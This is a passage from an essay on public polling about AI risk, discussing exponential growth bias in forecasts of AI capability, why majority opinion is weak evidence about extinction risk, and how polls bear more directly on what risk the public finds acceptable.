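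People can sometimes correct their mistakes about growth, and doing so may change what they support. In 2020, Joris Lammers and two colleagues found that many Americans thought of coronavirus cases as growing in a straight line, and that helping people avoid this error raised support for social distancing. A similar experiment on AI could show half the participants how the time horizon has grown, then ask everyone the same questions about capability, danger and policy.

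Research on exponential growth bias gives some reason to think the public underestimates what AI will be able to do, but almost none to think it underestimates the chance of extinction. Most of YouGov's respondents expected less change than even a straight-line forecast would predict, so something besides the bias must be involved, perhaps doubt that AI will ever be good at certain jobs. Expecting less than exponential growth is also a mistake only if people know that growth will stay exponential. Coronavirus cases stopped doubling when people changed their behavior or became immune, and AI progress could slow down for its own reasons. Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities wouldn't show that AI is dangerous without the other premises, about access, goals and defenses.

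### Why popularity isn't evidence

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* discussed Politico's poll and warned against treating majority opinion on extinction as a good proxy for reality. Popular opinion is sometimes a good proxy. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, their average can be remarkably accurate, because each of them can see the ox and their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. But people have no superintelligence to observe, and most of their opinions about it come from the same few news stories, films and conversations, so if those sources are wrong, polling more people won't correct the error.

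This also applies to polls that find little fear. The 67% of ABC's respondents who didn't say the risk of extinction was high are no better evidence that AI is safe than the other 33% are that it is dangerous. Americans' concern fell by seven points in 2024 and then rose again, but opinion doesn't determine the risk, so these changes don't show that Americans became safer and then less safe.

Public opinion matters more to the question of how much risk is acceptable. Two people can agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction and disagree about whether its benefits justify taking that chance. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle that disagreement, and everyone who would bear the risk has a stake in it. Polls are clearer on this question than on extinction. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In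 ABC's poll, fewer than half as many people saw a high risk of extinction, so most support for such standards must come from people with other reasons for wanting them.
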